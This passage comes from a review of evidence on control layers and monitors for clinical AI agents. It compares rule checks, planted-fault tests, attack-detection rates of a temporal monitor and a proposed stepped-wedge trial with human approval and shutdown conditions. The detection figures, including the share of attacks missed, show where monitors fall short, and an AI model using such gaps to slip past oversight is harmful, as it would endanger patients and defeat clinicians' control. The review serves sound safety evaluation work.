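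Their analysis of slow adoption is more useful, but its main claim, that UALM loses about 80% of its benefit if adoption stalls halfway, seems wrong. In the medium-sized hospital, normal adoption leads to 0.111 incidents per agent per month. This is 60% below the rate without governance, which must therefore be about 0.28. Stalled adoption leads to 0.186, so by these figures the hospital loses about 45% of the benefit.

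Prakash and colleagues describe their results as "model-based projections rather than observed performance". A hospital could use the model to decide what to measure in a pilot, starting with how often problems occur and how many of them staff or software detect.

### The tests compared

| Test | Material | Main result | Basis of the result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, violations | 300 ordinary and 50 adversarial simulated tasks | 0% with the checks | Follows from the design | The 23 rules hold if the code is correct and every call passes through it |
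| Hong and colleagues, task completion | 300 simulated tasks | 67% with the checks, 59% with the same tools without them | The benchmark's own grading | The checks did not reduce task completion on this benchmark |
| Wu and colleagues, planted faults | 1,500 altered proposals from 300 patients | 91.1% and 87.4% caught | Faults derived from the gates | The gates mostly work as specified |
| Wu and colleagues, speed | Retrospective records on one workstation | Under 1% of transaction time, and 4% in a surge | Direct measurement | The checks themselves are fast |
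| Kekatos and colleagues | Recorded non-clinical runs | 70.1% and 71.8% of attacks caught, with 29.3% false alarms | Labels from existing benchmarks | General rules can help choose runs for review |
| Prakash and colleagues | Three invented hospitals | 56–63% fewer incidents | Assumed rates of problems and detection | A hospital can see which rates it needs to measure |

These percentages are not directly comparable. ClinGuard's 91.1% is higher than the temporal monitor's 70.1%, but Wu and colleagues planted faults to match their own checks, while Kekatos and colleagues used attacks that other people had designed.

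### Evidence still missing from live care

No test has used a set of clinical faults collected independently of the checks. Wu and colleagues plan to build one from hospital incident reports and errors that clinicians identify while ClinGuard runs in shadow mode. Unlike planted faults, such a set would show how many real errors the rules do not cover.

Evidence from live use is scarce for clinical AI in general. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of how hospitals evaluate and monitor AI after development. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring but offered little mature evidence from systems in routine care. The search ended in February 2026 and covered all kinds of clinical AI, so a more recent study of a control plane may exist. The paper also cites an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, which many hospitals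 had already adopted. In that test, the model missed many cases and could have burdened staff with alerts.

None of the four studies measured patient outcomes. A check might stop 50 faulty orders a month, but if doctors would have caught 48 of them before signing, patients benefit from at most two of those stops. Patients could even be worse off if doctors read drafts less carefully because they trust the check.

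Wu and colleagues propose a trial at Duke Health that would begin to fill these gaps. It is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every hospital unit starts with usual care and changes to the new system at a randomly chosen time. With three units, the schedule might look like this:

| Unit | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usual care | Shadow mode | In use | In use | In use |
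| B | Usual care | Usual care | Shadow mode | In use | In use |
| C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Shadow mode | In use |

In months 5 and 6, the researchers could compare unit A with units B and C, where care has not yet changed. This comparison helps separate the system's effect from the effects of other changes during those months, such as new beds opening at a local nursing facility. When the system is in use, a person must still approve every action that affects anyone outside the hospital.

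The main outcomes are the time to complete a placement and how often staff have to redo work. The researchers would also count near misses and dangerous actions that ClinGuard stops, and compare results between patient groups, for example by language and insurance. A safety board would oversee the conditions for switching the agent off or reducing its autonomy.

The trial does not appear to have begun. The published plan gives no start date or number of units, and there seems to be no public registration as of October 2026. No prospective study of a comparable control plane in clinical use seems to have reported results.

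Even a successful trial would leave the value of the checks uncertain, because the units would receive the agent and ClinGuard together. If placements became faster, the agent's drafting might explain all of the improvement. Researchers could not measure the checks' value by counting the actions ClinGuard stops, because ClinGuard's own rules determine which actions are counted and the usual-care units have no equivalent figure. They could separate the two effects by adding units where staff approve the agent's drafts without ClinGuard, and having independent clinicians look for errors in all the units.
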